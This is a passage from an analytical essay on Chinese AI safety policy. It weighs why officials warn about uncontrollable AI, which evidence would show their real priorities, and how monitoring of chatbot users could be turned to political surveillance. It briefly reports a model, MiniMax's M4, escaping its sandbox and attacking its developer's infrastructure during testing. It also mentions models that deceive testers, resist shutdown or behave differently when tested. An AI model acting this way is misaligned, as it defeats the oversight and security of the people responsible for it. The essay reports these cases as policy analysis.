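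The main evidence against Lu's explanation is that much of the official language was addressed to a domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released the second version of its Framework during China's Cybersecurity Week. At the UN General Assembly a week later, China instead promoted a programme for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Xi's first known warning about technology getting out of control was in a speech to the Politburo, which the Party published in its own journal.

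The timing of official warnings does little to show whether they reflect real concern or a wish for prestige. As Chinese models improve, China can gain more influence by talking about safety, but accidents and misuse also become more dangerous. Either motive would therefore make official warnings more frequent in 2026. The two would be easier to tell apart if foreign interest in safety faded while Chinese models kept improving, because a government interested only in its standing could then drop the subject.

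### Different agencies, different aims

Rebecca Arcesati, in the same forum, notes that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She read an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, as suggesting an even wider meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power. In that sense, students who let a chatbot do their thinking would also be losing control of AI.

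Because the official formula has so many meanings, each agency can continue its existing work. The CAC can test for forbidden content, the industry ministry can pay for domestic chips, and both can report that they are making AI controllable. In the OpenClaw warnings that AI Safety in China reported, CNCERT stressed technical flaws, and the Ministry of State Security also warned of misinformation.

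The explanation that each agency has its own aims fits the evidence well, partly because almost any mix of policies would be consistent with it, including strict censorship, weak weapons tests and large chip subsidies. It is more useful when it predicts that a phrase's meaning will depend on which agency gets the staff and money to put it into practice.

The newer wording also leaves agencies less freedom to interpret it. An agency could hardly present domestic chips as a defence against a model that deceives its testers. Agencies also issue some rules jointly, as they did for AI agents in May 2026, so they have to agree at least partly on what the words mean.

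### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Four kinds of evidence would be more informative than further speeches. The table shows what we would expect to see if each motive were dominant. If agencies are pursuing separate aims, the results should be mixed and depend on which agency is in charge.

| Evidence | Concern about catastrophe | Political control | National standing |
|---|---|---|---|
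| Compulsory tests | Weapons knowledge and resistance to shutdown | Forbidden content | Tests that foreigners recognise |
| Who receives the results | Specialists who can advise on stopping a release | Content regulators and police | Foreign governments and customers |
| Models held back | Those with dangerous abilities, even at a commercial cost | Those that produce forbidden answers | Those that would embarrass China abroad |
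| Research money | Work on deception, weapons and loss of control | Filters and monitoring of opinion | Conferences and joint reports |

The evidence from compulsory tests suggests more concern about political control than about catastrophe. CAICT's November 2025 report acknowledges that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent. But the tests may reflect which problem regulators faced first. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) says that regulators built registration and testing to control information, then used the same tools for labelling AI-generated content, companion chatbots and agents. They could extend these tools again to dangerous capabilities. The next compulsory test will therefore be better evidence of current priorities than the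 existing ones.

Less is known about who receives the results. Companies submit content assessments to the CAC for registration, but no rule specifically requires developers to send it the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. 刘 reports, for example, that DeepSeek's new policy has the company record the safety margin of its most capable models internally. Companies may be showing such results to officials in private. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the officials understand them or have acted on them.

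There is now good evidence that developers hold back capabilities for reasons other than politics. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model in December 2026. During training and testing, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes, escaped its sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure. The restriction goes further than Z.ai's two-week delay in August, because MiniMax plans to give the restricted capabilities only to a limited number of approved research institutions.

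Those institutions are all Chinese, so the restriction may also keep a valuable code-breaking ability inside the country. The company seems to have made the decision itself. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications described the recent limits on frontier models as "self-initiated". The government is not known to have stopped any Chinese company from releasing a model because of a dangerous ability.

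That doesn't prove officials are indifferent. Webster notes that leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind American ones, so officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers first, giving China time to react. American and British government analysts had also rated the best Chinese models well behind American ones at cyberattacks. Webster thinks a lab demonstration that AI could help make a pathogen might persuade leaders to impose new controls. Even then, they might require safer training data or stronger refusals while still allowing open weights.

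Research money is the hardest of the four to trace, but the number of papers gives a rough idea of effort. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese researchers now produce 50 or more AI safety papers a month, up from only a couple a month in 2023. The podcast's host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce somewhere between 50 and a few hundred a month. Many of the Chinese papers closely resemble Western work on subjects such as self-replication and models that behave differently during tests.

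The researchers are evidently interested in more than censorship. But the count doesn't show who paid for the papers, and academics can choose subjects that interest foreign journals and colleagues. A breakdown of state grants between frontier safety, content filtering and domestic chips would be far better evidence, but none appears to be public.

### Monitoring what users ask

Whatever officials intend, someone who justifies a safety measure by appealing to official priorities may get it adopted sooner but lose control of how officials use it. This danger is clearest when developers monitor what users ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious queries as an early warning, but the same system could also find people who criticise the government.

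Chinese companies could introduce such monitoring quickly. TC260's emergency guidelines already call for providers to monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that Alibaba had described its content screening tools. American developers also monitor their users, so the important differences are what companies look for and who learns what they find.

A hypothetical chatbot has 20 million users, of whom 10 want help making a biological or chemical weapon in a given month. A filter catches 9 of them. It also wrongly flags one in 20,000 of the other users, or about 1,000 people, including chemistry students and crime novelists. Staff have to review about 1,009 cases, and fewer than 1% of them are real threats.

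To find those 9 people, the reviewers need context, which might include a user's earlier conversations or whether the user works in a laboratory. The company therefore keeps its records longer and links them to people's names. It also trains reviewers and sets up a channel for reporting the worst cases to the authorities.

If officials then asked the company to look for plans to protest as well, adding the category would take little work because the rest of the system is already in place. If 0.1% of users ask about a forbidden political subject, the system can identify 20,000 people, 2,000 times the number who want a weapon. An office that has to show results would find it much easier to produce political cases than weapons cases.

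Limiting the filter to "terrorism" would not prevent this, because art and research can count as terrorism under the sample questions in the China Media Project's analysis. A list of specific technical steps, such as ways to make a named pathogen spread more easily, would be harder to apply to other subjects. Companies could also delete unflagged conversations quickly and have biologists confirm a threat before reporting anyone. Outsiders would have trouble checking that companies followed these limits, and the police might still ask for the records.

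Chinese internet users are already under heavy surveillance, but additional surveillance could still matter because conversations with a chatbot can be very private. People who would never post a political opinion online may still ask a chatbot whether a law is unjust or how to help a relative in detention.

Monitoring an online service is less worthwhile when the model's weights are open, because a careful terrorist can use a downloaded copy instead. It would still have some value in catching careless attackers, but most of the people it exposed would be ordinary users. Monitoring makes more sense for restricted capabilities like those of MiniMax's M4. Closely monitoring a few approved laboratories could reveal misuse of a very dangerous ability while affecting few people.

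The same problem arises with robots as with chatbots. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Samm Sacks of New America heard participants discuss whether humanoid robots should have identity cards from manufacture to disposal, so that someone could monitor their safety in real time. Monitoring robots in family homes could also expose information about the families.

Several other frontier safety measures carry much less of this risk. Developers can test whether a model can design a pathogen or will accept shutdown, and can protect its weights from theft, without any information about its users. Xi's phrase "technical monitoring" is ambiguous, so people who cite it to justify a proposal can reduce the risk by specifying that developers should monitor their models, and by arguing separately for any measure that requires monitoring users.

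Even someone who cares only about catastrophes has a reason to take this choice seriously. The China Media Project cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information and public opinion among the technology's catastrophic risks. A monitoring system that made a biological attack slightly less likely could also increase the risk of such manipulation.
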